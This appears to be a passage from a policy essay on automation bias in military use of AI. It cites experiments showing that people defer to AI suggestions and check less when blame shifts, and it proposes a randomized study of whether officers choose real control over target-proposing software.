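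Experiments suggest that people easily start approving an automated system's suggestions by routine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes one in which 2,784 people reviewed labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when correcting them took even slightly more effort, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. An armed force could easily make rejecting a target as quick as approving one.

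High stakes do not reliably stop people from deferring to automated advice. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024) reports two experiments framed as drone warfare. Participants saw a reminder that mistakes could kill children, then decided whether ambiguous images showed enemies or civilians. An AI agent agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, they often changed their minds before deciding whether to fire. The researchers say the task was not meant to reproduce how armed forces identify targets, and the participants did not know the advice was random. But people who abandon a judgement because a machine disagrees are unlikely to stop many of its mistakes.

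People may also check less when they have someone else to blame. Emma Wiles, a Boston University researcher on AI and work, studied companies that give AI systems job titles and places on the organisation chart. According to HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, managers reviewed an AI system's work less carefully once they thought of it as a colleague. Fortune (2026) reports that staff were also more likely to blame AI "employees" for mistakes. This would make sense if people normally check more when they are personally accountable, but calling software a colleague may also have made managers trust it more.

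That finding seems at odds with the lending-team experiments by Nyilasy and colleagues, in which people held a human more responsible when the teammate was an AI system. The label may explain the difference, since a job title could make software seem more independent. Armed forces that call software a "teammate" should consider whether this makes officers less careful with its output.

### How to test commanders directly

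Surveys of officers record the views of the relevant people but do not show how they would behave. Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer who studies military technology, surveyed officers at American war colleges in 2023 and reported that human oversight made them more willing to trust AI-enabled weapons. But it is easy to want a human supervisor when somebody else will be the supervisor. US Navy sailors likewise told the Navy they preferred physical throttles, but they did not have to pay for them or argue with a superior to get them.

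A better test would make officers give something up for the option they choose. Researchers could offer serving officers a shift supervising software that proposes targets in a simulated campaign. Each officer could accept the shift with 20 seconds to review each target, accept it with more time and access to the underlying intelligence, or decline it and leave it to a colleague.

The researchers would then vary two conditions at random. Half of the officers would expect to defend any wrongful strike in person before a board of senior officers, while the other half would expect no review. Getting real control would take an hour of extra training for half of each group, and a full day and a formal request to a superior for the rest. If the model is right, expecting a review should lead more officers to choose control when it takes only an hour, and more to decline the post when it takes a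 day and a formal request.

The software would make some mistakes that a careful officer could find. The researchers could record who opened the intelligence files, who caught the mistakes, and who only filled in the form saying they had checked. This would distinguish officers who used their control from those who had only gained a better defence against blame. In another version, the board could question officers who declined the post about attacks they failed to prevent as a result, to test whether blame for inaction makes officers less likely to avoid the post.

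Such a study would need roughly 650 officers, about 160 in each of four groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 45% in the share choosing real control. Testing whether the effect of blame depends on what officers must give up for control would take closer to 1,000. Even then, the experiment would probably understate how strongly officers react to blame, because a mock board is much less frightening than a court-martial.

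Armed forces could also study their own records, as Prendergast did with police records. If US Navy ships recorded how often their crews practised transferring steering control, the Navy could check whether crews practised more after it began requiring captains to certify that their crews could do it. Other reforms after the McCain collision would complicate the comparison. But if captains signed the certificates and their crews practised no more than before, the rule would have added paperwork without improving control.
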